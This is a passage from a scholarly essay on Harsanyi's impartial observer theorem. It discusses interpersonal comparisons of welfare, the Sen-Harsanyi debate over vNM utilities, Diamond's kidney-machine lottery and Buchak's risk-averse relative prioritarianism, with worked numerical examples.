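Mongin also rejects Uniformity, but for a different reason. He adapts La Fontaine's fable about a rich, anxious banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker. In his version, the banker would give up his money to have the shoemaker's cheerful temper, and the shoemaker would accept the banker's worries to have his wealth. Each fully understands the other's life, including the tastes that go with it. The principle of Acceptance can't settle their disagreement, because it covers only choices between two states for the same person. Mongin sees no contradiction in the two men wanting to swap lives.

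If the shoemaker and the banker knew all of psychology, they would make the same predictions. They might agree, for example, that the shoemaker's life satisfies the shoemaker's desires better than the banker's life satisfies the banker's. Mongin sets aside the difficulty of comparing degrees of satisfaction and points out that a prediction about satisfaction is not a preference. The shoemaker could accept the prediction and still want to be the banker, perhaps because he thinks wealth is worth the worry. The two men could predict each other's preferences between the two lives, but they would be predicting that those preferences differ.

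In Mongin's view, Harsanyi missed this because, when he argued for Uniformity, he switched from discussing what observers prefer to discussing amounts of utility, meaning how far a situation satisfies someone's preferences. Psychological laws might give every observer the same amounts, but it doesn't follow that any observer prefers the alternative with the larger amount.

Harsanyi could reply that his observer, being selfish, wants as much satisfaction as she can get. Greaves and Lederman note that he sometimes seems to mean a feeling of satisfaction rather than the fulfilment of preferences. If every observer wanted only satisfaction and measured it in the same way, Uniformity would follow. But this reply assumes a view about what makes a life good. An observer who valued knowledge for its own sake would have to ignore that preference, while one who cared only about feeling satisfied could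 keep hers.

Kolm replied to Broome in 1994, and in a correction to that reply, *The meaning of "fundamental preferences"* (1995), he describes these preferences as "interpersonally comparable, ordinal and eudemonistic". "Eudemonistic" means concerned with happiness or well-being, and Mongin reports that Kolm confirmed that he was comparing people's well-being. On this reading, ranking Ann in x above Bob in y means judging that Ann would be better off, regardless of which life anyone would choose. This answers Broome's objection but raises a similar problem, because the comparison no longer depends on what observers want. The comparison also wouldn't be enough for Harsanyi, because an ordinal scale gives only the order of the lives, and averaging also requires the sizes of the gaps between them.

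### One formula for each observer

Without Uniformity, only Mongin's "Many Impartial Observers" theorem remains. Each observer i ranks states by her own average,

Wᵢ(x) = (1/n)[uᵢ₁(x) + … + uᵢₙ(x)],

where uᵢⱼ represents person j's preferences on observer i's scale.

If Acceptance covers outcome lotteries, the observers can disagree only about how much weight each person's utilities should have, which in a town of two people comes down to a single ratio. They also agree about any change that benefits somebody and harms nobody, but Pareto's followers could already approve such changes without an observer. For conflicts like the one over the tax laws, the theorem still leaves Ann and Bob with separate social welfare functions, roughly as Bergson did.

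Harsanyi may have come to accept this. Kaneko and Nzitat (2007) write in *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi’s Preference Utilitarianism* that he seemed to retreat in later work from the claim that the observer's ranking is society's ranking, and to regard it only as one person's ethical preferences. They follow Pattanaik in distinguishing private preferences, each person's ethical preferences, and society's preferences. In their model, an ordinary person forms ethical preferences with limited and sometimes false beliefs about what others want, and she may ignore everyone except her relatives and neighbours. They consider her comparisons between people rather arbitrary from an objective point of view.

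### Combining the observers

If observers disagree, the town could try adding up their scores, as Pattanaik's suggestion would require. The observer with scales of 2 and 3 gives x a score of 1, and the observer with scales of 4 and 3 gives it 2. Both give y a score of 1.5, so x and y tie with a total of 3 each.

The tie depends on how we wrote the second observer's scales. Scales of 2 and 1.5, or of 8 and 6, would represent the same preferences as 4 and 3. With 2 and 1.5, she scores x at 1 and y at 0.75, so the town's totals are 2 for x and 2.25 for y. With 8 and 6, the totals are 5 for x and 4.5 for y. To add the scores, the town needs an exchange rate between the two observers' units. It had the same problem with Ann's and Bob's utilities, so Kaneko and Nzitat treat interpersonal comparison as a problem for both stages. An observer who didn't know whether her values were Ann's or Bob's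 couldn't avoid this problem by averaging the two sets of scores, since she would need the same exchange rate.

Mongin has a further doubt about Pattanaik's suggestion because the aggregation theorem relies on a Pareto principle. He questions whether unanimity should settle conflicts between moral judgments so directly.

The town might instead use only the comparisons on which all observers agree, which would be a cautious version of Adler's proposal to base comparisons on many spectators' rankings. Suppose a policy gives Ann a gain of 0.9 on her own scale and Bob a loss of 0.5 on his. One observer compares a gain of 1.8 with a loss of 1.5, and the other compares 3.6 with 1.5, so both approve. If Ann gains only 0.5 and Bob still loses 0.5, the first observer compares 1 with 1.5 and rejects the policy, while the second compares 2 with 1.5 and approves, so the town has no ranking.

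A gap in the ranking may be acceptable. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) uses an incomplete ordering to model approximate comparisons between people, and argues that this fits people's intuitions. But the gaps grow as more observers join. An observer with scales of 1 and 3 would reject even the first policy, because she compares a gain of 0.9 with a loss of 1.5. If one observer gives Ann almost no weight and another gives Bob almost none, they will agree about hardly anything on which Ann and Bob disagree. The town would then have to exclude some observers for a reason that didn't already assume the right scale.

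Unanimous preferences can also conflict if observers don't have to satisfy Acceptance. Greaves and Lederman give an example with this structure. Ann and Bob each prefer state w to state z for themselves, but everybody would rather be Ann in z than Bob in w, and would rather be Bob in z than Ann in w. A ranking that respects all these preferences would have to place Ann in w above Ann in z, then Bob in w, then Bob in z, and then Ann in w again, so it would be circular.

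Acceptance rules out this circle. If Ann's preferences are transitive, she can fit the example only by preferring to be Bob in z rather than in w, the reverse of what Bob wants. But Greaves and Lederman doubt that full information and ordinary standards of rationality would make everyone satisfy Acceptance. They conclude that a theory that bases comparisons of well-being on extended preferences must either override people's preferences about their own lives in some cases, leave a great many comparisons undecided, or rely on what they consider an unattractive account of how preferences determine well-being.

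In a companion paper, Greaves and Lederman argue that combining different people's extended preferences also leads to a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of apparently modest conditions. Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up one of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. One way to do this is to let the other options determine the scale.

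### A scale from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism gives each person a utility of 0 for their worst outcome among the alternatives and 1 for their best, then adds everyone's utilities. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it from Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and an axiom of impartiality. Under this axiom, two gambles are equally good for society if two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent.

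They measure strength of preference by probabilities. Suppose Ann finds one gamble as good as a 70 per cent chance of her best outcome, with her worst outcome otherwise, and finds another as good as a 50 per cent chance. Her preference for the first gamble then has a strength of 0.2. If Bob prefers the second gamble with a strength of 0.2, the gambles are equally good under the axiom. Together with the axioms of the aggregation theorem, this axiom gives everyone's 0-to-1 utilities equal weight. The argument doesn't require anyone to compare being Ann with being Bob.

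If x and y are the only alternatives, Ann's and Bob's utilities run from 0 to 1, so the two states tie. But adding a third state can change the result, as it did with the similar scale that Gajdos and Kandil used. Suppose the third state is worth 2 to Ann on her old scale and 0 to Bob. To fit Ann's utilities between 0 and 1 again, we must halve them, so x is worth 0.5 to her, while y is still worth 1 to Bob. The town now ranks y above x, although neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind about x or y.

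The method can also give equal weight to very unequal interests. Suppose the only choices before the town are whether Ann gets a hip operation and what colour Bob's bus will be. Each person's best outcome is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0, so Ann's operation counts for no more than Bob's favourite colour. Adding alternatives in which Bob could be seriously ill would shrink the difference in value between the colours on his scale, but someone would have to decide which alternatives to include.

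Karni and Weymark present their measure as a normative judgment and don't claim that it is the only possible measure. They also use this judgment to answer the separate objection that vNM utilities may not measure welfare. They acknowledge that the measure treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. An observer could adopt the scale because she thought it fair, but her reason would then be fairness and not her own preferences between lives.

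### A scale based on welfare

Broome is sure that people's well-being can be compared, and concludes that the comparisons must come from something other than preferences. In a later essay, *Extended preferences* (1998), he uses this conclusion to reject ordinalism, the view that information about well-being can come only from preferences. Harsanyi's defenders could accept the same conclusion. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, notes that Weymark suggested defending Harsanyi with an account of well-being that doesn't depend on preferences, and that Mathias Risse developed a version based on idealised desires.

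If observers measured welfare in the same way, they could agree about how much Ann gains and how much Bob loses. Mongin finds this roughly plausible but thinks it leaves no theorem to prove. Harsanyi derives averaging from axioms about the observer's preferences, but an argument that begins with amounts of welfare needs a separate reason for averaging them.

An objective account also conflicts with one of Harsanyi's basic commitments. De Vita, in *Individual Preferences and Social Justice*, quotes his "principle of preference autonomy", which holds that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, makes the less strict demand that each person should, as far as is reasonable, be able to recognise in a public standard of welfare the things she wants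 for herself, weighted to reflect their importance to her.

The conflict would be smaller if Ann's and Bob's own preferences determined the utilities within each of their lives, as Acceptance requires, and the objective account determined only how much a step on Ann's scale counts against a step on Bob's. But comparing Ann's research grant with Bob's bonus would still require weighing a chance of adding to knowledge against a more comfortable life, and Broome doubts that any objective scale completely ranks amounts of one good against amounts of another.

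## Whether the numbers added up are welfare

Suppose the observers did share one scale, so that the town had a single ranking. That ranking would order states by average vNM utility, whereas average utilitarians want to order them by average welfare, or how well off people are. Harsanyi treated the two averages as the same. Amartya Sen argued in 1976, 1977 and 1986 that Harsanyi's theorems don't show that they are the same.

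Ann's vNM utility of 0.7 for a strawberry means only that she finds it as good as a 70 per cent chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. The strawberry needn't give her 70 per cent of the extra welfare she would get from having a banana instead of a coconut. It might give her only half, and she might still prefer it to a 60 per cent chance of the banana because she dislikes risk.

Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, quotes from the exchange between Sen and Harsanyi. Sen accepted that a moral ranking that meets Harsanyi's conditions is a sum of vNM utilities, which he called V-values. But he saw "no obligation to talk about V-values only" when discussing welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen would have people act as good utilitarians while refusing to use the name, which he called a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".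 Here Harsanyi assumes that anyone who maximises a sum of vNM utilities is a utilitarian, which is what Sen disputed.

The economist John Weymark added a second point in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. The squares of Ann's utilities for the four fruits are 0, 0.16, 0.49 and 1, which rank the fruits in the same order. The squares can also describe her preferences between gambles, as long as we take square roots before working out the expected value. If we describe everyone by squared numbers, the observer's ranking of states stays the same, but we calculate it by adding the square roots of people's numbers instead of the numbers themselves. Weymark concluded that the plain sum in Harsanyi's formula has no significance, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

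### When utility is the square root of welfare

Suppose that we can measure welfare without using gambles, and that Ann's and Bob's vNM utilities are each the square root of their own welfare. In state x, each has a welfare of 4. In state y, Ann has 9 and Bob has 0.

| State | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Summed welfare | Summed utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| y | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

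An observer with an equal chance of being Ann or Bob prefers x and satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, but a utilitarian prefers y because it contains more welfare.

The observer's ranking is prioritarian, meaning that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. If Bob rises from 0 to 1, the sum of square roots goes up by 1. Someone at 4 must rise to 9 to add as much. Bob's priority depends on how badly off he is in absolute terms, not on whether Ann has more.

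The square root reflects caution about risk. A coin toss between 9 and 0 has an expected welfare of 4.5, but its expected utility is 1.5, the same as that of a certain welfare of 2.25. Ann would therefore take 3 for certain over the toss. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow both this caution and the opposite attitude. If utility were the square of welfare, x would score 32 and y would score 81, and gains to the better off would count for more. Harsanyi's ranking is sure to match the utilitarian one only if utility is linear in welfare, meaning that each extra unit of welfare adds the same amount of utility.

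### Roemer's example

The economist John Roemer describes two people who are just alike, Alicia and Bogdan, in "Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Is Not a Utilitarian", a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark. Alicia cares only about her own welfare. If she receives a sum of money for certain, her welfare is its square root. She is usually in low spirits, but a lottery excites her, and while she faces one her welfare is the square root of its average payout. She therefore prefers whichever lottery pays more on average, so her vNM utility can be the amount of money, which is the square of the welfare she gets from it.

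Suppose the observer must choose between giving Alicia £100 and Bogdan nothing, and giving each of them £36. If she gives the two people equal weight, she compares an average vNM utility of 50 with one of 36 and chooses the unequal division. But average welfare is 5 under the unequal division and 6 under the equal one, so a utilitarian would choose the equal division. Roemer concludes that Harsanyi confused a mathematical sum of vNM utilities with utilitarianism. This observer errs in the opposite direction from the prioritarian one, because she gives the worse off less weight than a utilitarian would.

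Harsanyi could object that Alicia's excitement is something that happens to her, so a full description of the outcomes would distinguish winning £100 in a draw from simply receiving £100. We then couldn't infer her utility for either from her preferences between sums of money. This is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't defend the theorem against the square-root case, where nobody gets excited about gambling. But both examples assume that amounts of welfare exist apart from anyone's choices between gambles, which some of Harsanyi's defenders deny.

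In another chapter of the same book, Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson and Weymark rework Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to start from people's utility functions, which may be comparable between people, and not just from their preferences. They find support for a weighted utilitarian sum only if gains and losses are comparable between people and the value each function gives a gamble is its expected utility. They see nothing in expected utility theory that justifies excluding other functions from the start.

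### Bernoulli's hypothesis

John Broome considered a principle that would make vNM utilities a measure of welfare, and named it Bernoulli's hypothesis after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. Under this hypothesis, one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. If this is true, a person's welfare numbers are vNM utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The square-root case then can't arise, because a toss between 9 and 0 has an expected welfare of 4.5 and would be better for Ann than a certain 4.

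The hypothesis is about what is good for Ann, not what she prefers. Broome therefore takes Harsanyi's theorems to be about what is better for people. Harsanyi intended them to be about preferences. On that reading, his defenders must also assume that Ann prefers whatever is better for her, and is therefore neutral about risks to her own welfare.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome admits the hypothesis looks implausible at first. It implies that someone with a good life would do no worse by tossing a coin to double her welfare or lose all of it, and that with slightly better odds the toss would be good for her. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer an indirect argument for the hypothesis. Together, their impartiality principle and the aggregation theorem imply that utility must depend on welfare in the same way for everybody, so the same attitude to risks in welfare is correct for everyone.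 If there has to be a single correct attitude, neutrality seems the least arbitrary. But utility could equally well be the square root of welfare for everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves find it incredible that the same attitude must be correct for everyone, and this might also be a reason to doubt one of the premises.

Broome also suggests using the hypothesis to define amounts of welfare, because he doubts that people have a clear idea of how much better one thing is than another, as opposed to which is better. If an outcome is as good for Ann as a coin toss between a better outcome and a worse one, it is by definition halfway between them in welfare. Because Ann's caution helps determine these amounts, it can't count against the hypothesis. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark granted that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature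 of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he found their proposal inadequate as a normative argument.

### Whether welfare had an exact meaning to begin with

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in welfare to be twice as large as another. She compares this to removal men who can agree on which of two cubic boxes is bigger without knowing what "twice as big" means. A box with sides twice as long has four times the face area and eight times the volume. The question of whether one box is twice as big as another has no answer until somebody picks a meaning.

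She also compares welfare with mass in physics. Newton's followers used one word where the theory of relativity distinguishes two quantities, and it is unclear which they meant. A modern author who chooses one of the two makes the word more exact without misrepresenting Newton. Greaves calls the dispute between Sen and Harsanyi "a semantic storm in a teacup", and thinks Harsanyi could likewise define amounts of welfare so that they match vNM utilities within each person's life. Sen's question of whether vNM utility really measures welfare would then have no answer, because there was no exact earlier quantity to compare it with.

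Greaves requires a new definition of welfare to fit what people already say about it, for instance that $100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. She thinks vNM utility fits well because it reflects how much a change matters to someone. But suppose each of three jobs would make Ann as happy as Bob, and they differ only in that Ann is more cautious. If their preferences determine what is good for them, defining welfare as vNM utility puts the middle job closer to the best one for Ann than for Bob. A critic can say that this is no longer what anybody meant by welfare. If the critic is right, Harsanyi has changed the meaning of the word, not just made it more exact.

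Even if the definition is acceptable, it supports utilitarianism less than it may seem to. In the square-root example, it changes the welfare levels in state x from 4 and 4 to 2 and 2, and those in state y from 9 and 0 to 3 and 0. State x now has more total welfare, but the observer already preferred x. A utilitarian who favoured y because it contained more happiness, say, has no new reason to change their mind. A prioritarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises can agree with him about every choice between states and disagree only about which numbers to call welfare.

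### Measuring welfare without gambles

Sen's objection is strongest if welfare can be measured without involving risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk examine six ways to do this, some of which health economists use.

One method values health conditions using trade-offs between people. If moving four people from a neutral condition to condition s is as good as moving one person from the neutral condition to good health, s has a value of one quarter. This assumes that benefits to different people add up, which is the claim Harsanyi's theorems were meant to support. A prioritarian would also object that the answers already include extra concern for the worse off, so the numbers don't measure welfare alone.

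Trade-offs over time avoid this circularity. If four years in condition s are as good for Ann as one year in good health, s is again worth one quarter. But we must then assume that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, so that a tenth extra year adds as much as the first. A similar method measures achievements by how much pleasure would make up for their absence. It works only if the value of an achievement doesn't depend on how much pleasure accompanies it.

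The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting just-noticeable differences, the smallest increases in pleasure that a person can detect. His proposal assumes that pleasure is all that matters and that each of these steps is worth the same. Someone who notices finer differences would then gain more welfare from the same pay rise. Greaves sees no reason why ten steps near the bottom of the scale should matter as much as ten near the top. Hormone levels or the firing rates of neurons might provide a physical scale for pleasure, but the same physical change could do more good in some circumstances than in others.

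The least restrictive method compares changes directly. If moving from a poor job to a middling one is as good for Ann as moving from the middling job to an excellent one, the middling job is halfway between the other two. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Adler and Stefánsson both favour this method. It assumes only that such comparisons have consistent answers, which Greaves doubts. If they do, Sen's question is a real one, because Ann could judge the two steps equal and still prefer the middling job to a coin toss between the other two. Her vNM utility would then not measure her welfare.

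### Adding strength of preference

Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont proposed in 1998 to add the missing connection to Harsanyi's argument as a premise, and Mongin worked out the details in 2002. They suppose that people have preferences of different strengths, so that Ann may want to move from the poor job to the middling one exactly as much as from the middling one to the excellent one. A further axiom connects these strengths with gambles, and in this case it requires Ann to be indifferent between the middling job and a coin toss between the other two. Her vNM utilities then measure the strength of her preferences, and they also measure her welfare if welfare consists in satisfying preferences according to their strength.

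The axiom rules out the cautious Ann by assumption. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, call the approach question-begging for this reason, although Mongin had helped devise it. They add that most economists think of preference only as an order of choice, and that nothing suggests Harsanyi disagreed.

Their own argument is less direct and covers only the aggregation theorem. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes by total welfare when nothing is uncertain. Their main assumption is that she can extend this ranking to gambles while meeting the theorem's conditions, which are the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms and a Pareto principle. They prove that, given this assumption and some technical conditions, people's welfare numbers must be vNM utilities.

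The square-root case shows why. The utilitarian is indifferent between giving Ann 25 units of welfare and Bob 0 and giving Ann 0 and Bob 25. If she satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, her ranking is also given by a weighted sum of their vNM utilities, and this indifference makes the two weights equal. She is also indifferent between giving Ann 25 and Bob 0 and giving Ann 16 and Bob 9, since both total 25. But the square roots sum to 5 in the first case and 7 in the second, which contradicts her indifference. So if she can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, utility can't be the square root of welfare.

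From this Fleurbaey and Mongin derive a weighted sum of welfare for any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions, though the weights may be unequal. Greaves objects that if welfare had no exact meaning beforehand, their extra welfare numbers are "just so much uninterpreted mathematics". Sen could object instead that welfare is real and their main assumption is false. Suppose a coin toss will give Ann and Bob either 9 units of welfare each or 0 each, and both would rather have a certain 4. A utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare prefers the toss, against their unanimous preference, because its expected total is 9 rather than 8. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that one can escape their conclusion by rejecting Harsanyi's conditions on gambles. A utilitarian who replies that the toss is better for both Ann and Bob, and that they are too cautious about their own welfare, is relying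 on Bernoulli's hypothesis.

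## Attitudes to risk and attitudes to inequality

Ann can be cautious about her own welfare without minding that she has more than Bob, and someone else may hate inequality but love to gamble. In Harsanyi's argument, the observer's attitude to risk nevertheless determines how she judges inequality, because she treats an unequal distribution as a gamble that she might lose.

The observer prefers the town's first tax law, which is unequal, if her utility is proportional to income, and the second, which is equal, if her utility is the square root of income. She does not consider the gap between Ann and Bob in either case. By Acceptance, she takes the shape of her utility function from the residents' choices between gambles, so she might switch from the second law to the first if they all became more willing to take risks. But neither law involves gambling, since Ann and Bob know exactly what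 they would earn under each. Bob could reasonably ask why his income should depend on how people feel about lotteries.

Harsanyi's defenders have a partial answer. People are cautious about money partly because an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which is a good reason to tax Ann even if nobody gambles. But a person can also be cautious about welfare itself, as in the square-root example. The observer then favours the worse off for a reason unrelated to how much the money benefits them.

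### Losses to one person and gains to another

Suppose Ann accepts a coin toss that costs her 10 units of utility on tails and brings her 20 on heads. If the coin lands tails, she is worse off, but she had an even chance of the 20. Now suppose a law takes 10 from Bob and gives 20 to Ann. To an observer who may be either of them, the law looks like the toss, so the observer approves of it. But Bob never had a chance of the 20, and Ann's gain doesn't make up for his loss.

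Rawls made this complaint, which philosophers call the separateness of persons, in *A Theory of Justice*, where he accused utilitarians of failing to take seriously the distinction between persons. He directed it at the view that society should maximise total utility. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) adapts it to average utility and to arguments from choice in ignorance. When someone gives up utility in one possible outcome to gain more in another, the trade is justified to the loser because the loser is also the gainer. A trade between Ann and Bob lacks this justification because one of them loses and the other gains.

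Almost any policy leaves somebody worse off than another policy would have, so the objection can't be that nobody may ever lose for someone else's benefit. Buchak presents the disagreement as one about how much the best-off person must gain to justify taking one unit of utility from the worst-off person. A utilitarian would accept a gain of one unit, while under maximin no gain is large enough. Rawls thought it an extreme psychological demand to ask the worst off to accept less so that people who already have more can gain. Maximin makes a demand on the better off too, but he thought they could meet it more easily because they are already more fortunate.

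Buchak agrees that it is easier, but only up to a point. The better off might accept a loss of 20 so that the worse off gain 10, but they may not so easily accept a loss of 2,000 for the same gain. If she is right, the separateness of persons is a reason to ask for more than a one-for-one trade, but it doesn't rule out trades altogether.

Harsanyi's defenders can reply that his observer does keep people separate, since she takes on each resident's preferences in turn, never blends them into one set of desires, and counts Bob's loss in full. But she then averages across residents, which is what Rawls objected to. The only justification for averaging in the thought experiment is that a single chooser, who is not Bob, would accept the trade if she had an equal chance of each place.

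In a dispute about coin tosses, Harsanyi did answer the narrower complaint that Bob never had a chance of the larger share.

### Diamond's example

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond published a comment on Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, and Grant and colleagues adapt an example from it to the impartial observer. Suppose that Ann and Bob both need a kidney machine and the town has only one. The observer thinks that having the machine is equally good whether one is Ann or Bob, and that going without it is equally bad. We can assign a utility of 1 to having it and 0 to going without it.

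If the town gives the machine to Ann, the observer has a half chance of being Ann and so of having the machine. If the town tosses a fair coin for it, she has a quarter chance of being Ann and winning and a quarter chance of being Bob and winning, so her chance of having the machine is again a half. Her expected utility is 0.5 in both cases, so she is indifferent.

Diamond argued that a fair-minded person might prefer the toss because it gives Bob a chance too. Many societies seem to agree, since they have used lotteries to decide who serves in the army, who gets a school place or public housing, and even who is thrown out of a lifeboat. The observer can't share this preference, because she cares only about her total chance of having the machine, not how that chance is divided between Ann and Bob.

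Harsanyi replied in 1975. According to Grant and colleagues, he doubted that lotteries made anything fairer. Even if they did, he argued, the town would not need to hold one, because "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given Bob and every other child, before they were born, an equal chance of being each individual.

This reply works only if there really was such a lottery. It isn't enough that the observer doesn't know who she is. The reply also seems to justify too much. If a lottery before birth makes it fair to give the machine to Ann, it makes a hereditary aristocracy fair too, since everyone had the same chance of being born a duke.

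Harsanyi's defenders could instead redescribe the outcomes. Grant and colleagues note that Broome dealt with fairness in 1991 by counting how a good was allocated as part of the outcome. If Bob goes without the machine because he lost a toss, that is then a different outcome from going without it because the town chose Ann. Suppose the observer values the first at 0.1 and the second at 0, and values having the machine at 1 however she got it. The toss is now worth 0.55 and the gift to Ann is still worth 0.5, so she prefers the toss without breaking any axiom about gambles.

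The difficulty is Acceptance, because the observer may distinguish these two outcomes for Bob only if Bob does. If he cares only about the machine, she must value both at 0, and the tie returns. Someone who thinks the toss is fairer regardless of how Bob feels about it can't express that view by describing the outcomes in more detail.

### Life chances and accidents of birth

Grant and colleagues obtain a preference for the toss differently. They call outcome lotteries "life chances" and identity lotteries "accidents of birth", and allow the observer to treat the two differently. In their weakened version of Harsanyi's theorem, the observer applies an increasing function, φ, to each person's expected utility before averaging.

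If the machine goes to Ann, the two expected utilities are 1 and 0. If the town tosses a coin, both are 0.5. The observer's preference then depends on the shape of φ, which in this example is the same for both people:

| Function applied to expected utility | Value of giving the machine to Ann | Value of the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line: U | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Concave: square root of U | 0.5 | 0.71 |
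| Convex: U squared | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A concave function gets flatter as it rises, so raising Bob's chance from zero to a half adds more than raising Ann's from a half to certainty. Grant and colleagues prove that the functions are concave exactly when the observer has a general preference for life chances. This means that when a risk could come either from what happens in the world or from who she turns out to be, she prefers that it come from the world or is indifferent. The proof assumes that whenever one resident prefers one outcome lottery to another, some other resident prefers the reverse.

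Suppose she doesn't care which kind of lottery a risk comes from. The toss must then be worth the same as the gift to Ann, so φ(0.5) must lie halfway between φ(0) and φ(1). The same holds for every other pair of values and every probability, so each φ is a straight line and the observer's ranking is Harsanyi's sum again. This indifference follows from applying the independence axiom to gambles that mix the two kinds of lottery, though Harsanyi never stated it as a premise. On this analysis, he and Diamond disagree about whether a chance that Bob really has is worth more than one that exists only in the observer's imagination.

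Separating the lotteries also helps with a problem about caution. Suppose the good is divisible, and the observer thinks that any given share of it would be worth the same to her whether she were Ann or Bob. Ann finds an even chance of getting the whole good as attractive as getting half of it for sure. Bob, who is more cautious, finds the same chance only as attractive as getting a third for sure. By Acceptance, facing that chance as Ann is as good for the observer as having half the good, and facing it as Bob is as good as having a third, so she would rather face it as Ann.

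Harsanyi's observer can't have this preference. She gives the whole good the same utility for both people, and likewise having none of it, so an even chance of the whole must also have the same utility for both. Ann's half is therefore worth as much as Bob's third, which means equal shares aren't equally valuable. To keep adding up utilities, the observer would have to conclude that a half share does more for Bob than for Ann, only because he is more cautious.

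Allowing for people's caution doesn't always support Diamond's argument. Grant and colleagues imagine a society in which everybody hates facing risks, while the observer is almost neutral about the risk in her identity lottery. She might prefer most matters to be settled by the time people are born, so that they know their fates and don't have to worry. In the kidney machine example, she would then give the machine to Ann without tossing a coin.

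A well-known awkward consequence of preferring a toss is that the observer seems committed to tossing again and again. If the coin lands in Ann's favour, giving her the machine now produces the same allocation as giving it to her at the start, which the observer thought worse than a toss. The obvious answer is that Bob has now had his chance, but this makes the history of an allocation matter, as it does in Broome's proposal.

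A selfish observer also has no obvious reason to care where her chance comes from. She wants the machine for herself, and she has a half chance of getting it whether or not the town tosses a coin. If she still prefers the toss, she seems to care about fairness to Bob. This may be a good moral concern, but Harsanyi wanted to show that a chooser with no moral concerns would become impartial through ignorance alone.

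Finally, the new functions allow observers to disagree in another way. Grant and colleagues suppose that everyone knows how well off each person would be under every policy. Two observers could still rank the policies differently because their attitudes to identity lotteries differ. One can secure agreement by assuming that the observer's utility for being Ann equals both Ann's welfare and Ann's own vNM utility. Grant and colleagues point out that this goes some way beyond Harsanyi's claim to have derived utilitarianism from rationality alone.

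### Buchak's cautious observer

Lara Buchak keeps the equal chances but changes how the observer values gambles. She thinks it can be rational to give an outcome more weight than its probability because it is among the gamble's worse outcomes. Such preferences violate the independence axiom.

In her example, policy X leaves 20 per cent of people scraping by in unpleasant jobs, with a utility of 1. Another 50 per cent have enough money but work long and boring hours, with a utility of 4. A further 29 per cent have well-paid and pleasant work, with a utility of 6, and the last 1 per cent are very rich and fulfilled, with a utility of 7. Policy Y gives everybody a utility of 4. The average under X is 4.01, so Harsanyi's observer slightly prefers X.

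We can reach the same average by starting from the bottom. Everyone has at least 1, the top 80 per cent have 3 more than that, the top 30 per cent have another 2, and the top 1 per cent have another 1. This gives

1 + (0.8 × 3) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.01 × 1) = 4.01.

A cautious observer gives less weight to benefits she would get only if she were lucky. For example, she might square each fraction, so that 0.8 becomes 0.64, 0.3 becomes 0.09 and 0.01 becomes 0.0001. Policy X is then worth only 3.1001, and she prefers Y. Under maximin, X would be worth 1, because nothing above the minimum would count.

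Buchak calls the resulting view relative prioritarianism. Everybody's interests count, but those of the relatively worse off count for more. A person's priority depends on their rank relative to others, rather than on their absolute level of well-being as in ordinary prioritarianism. Buchak denies that this makes inequality bad in itself, since she holds that only individuals' interests matter.

Buchak makes the observer so cautious because of the principle about choosing for other people that Stefánsson borrowed. Suppose an acquaintance's shoulder hurts, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would slightly relieve a pulled muscle but do nothing for a spasm. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for somebody else unless they know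 that person would take the risk. She finds no similar rule for ordinary tastes, so someone buying ice cream for a person who may like chocolate or vanilla can only guess. She concludes that the observer should be as cautious as anyone could reasonably be.

This partly answers Bob's complaint about the tax laws. On Buchak's view, the right law doesn't depend on how bold the residents are, because the observer uses the same attitude to risk whatever theirs are. But Buchak has to give up Acceptance, since the observer ranks gambles on a bold resident's behalf more cautiously than the resident would.

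Buchak also thinks her view respects the separateness of persons. People may take more or less risk than the default with their own prospects, but society does not have the same freedom to move utility between people. Only one attitude to distributions is therefore correct, although many attitudes to risk are acceptable. She describes distributive ethics as "rational prudence on behalf of a stranger whose preferences you don't know".

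But a stranger is still one person, so if heat makes the acquaintance's shoulder worse, the man in pain is the same man who might have been cured. Under policy X, but not in the shoulder case, the people who scrape by and the people who get rich are different people. Giving extra weight to the worse off makes their losses harder to justify, but the justification still suits a single person with several possible futures.

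Buchak has another argument that avoids this problem. People can complain of a policy if they would have done better under an alternative, and she thinks those who are worse off are owed a stronger justification. This seems right, but it directly supports giving extra weight to the worse off, so someone who accepts it doesn't need to imagine choosing in ignorance.

### When the outcomes are uncertain too

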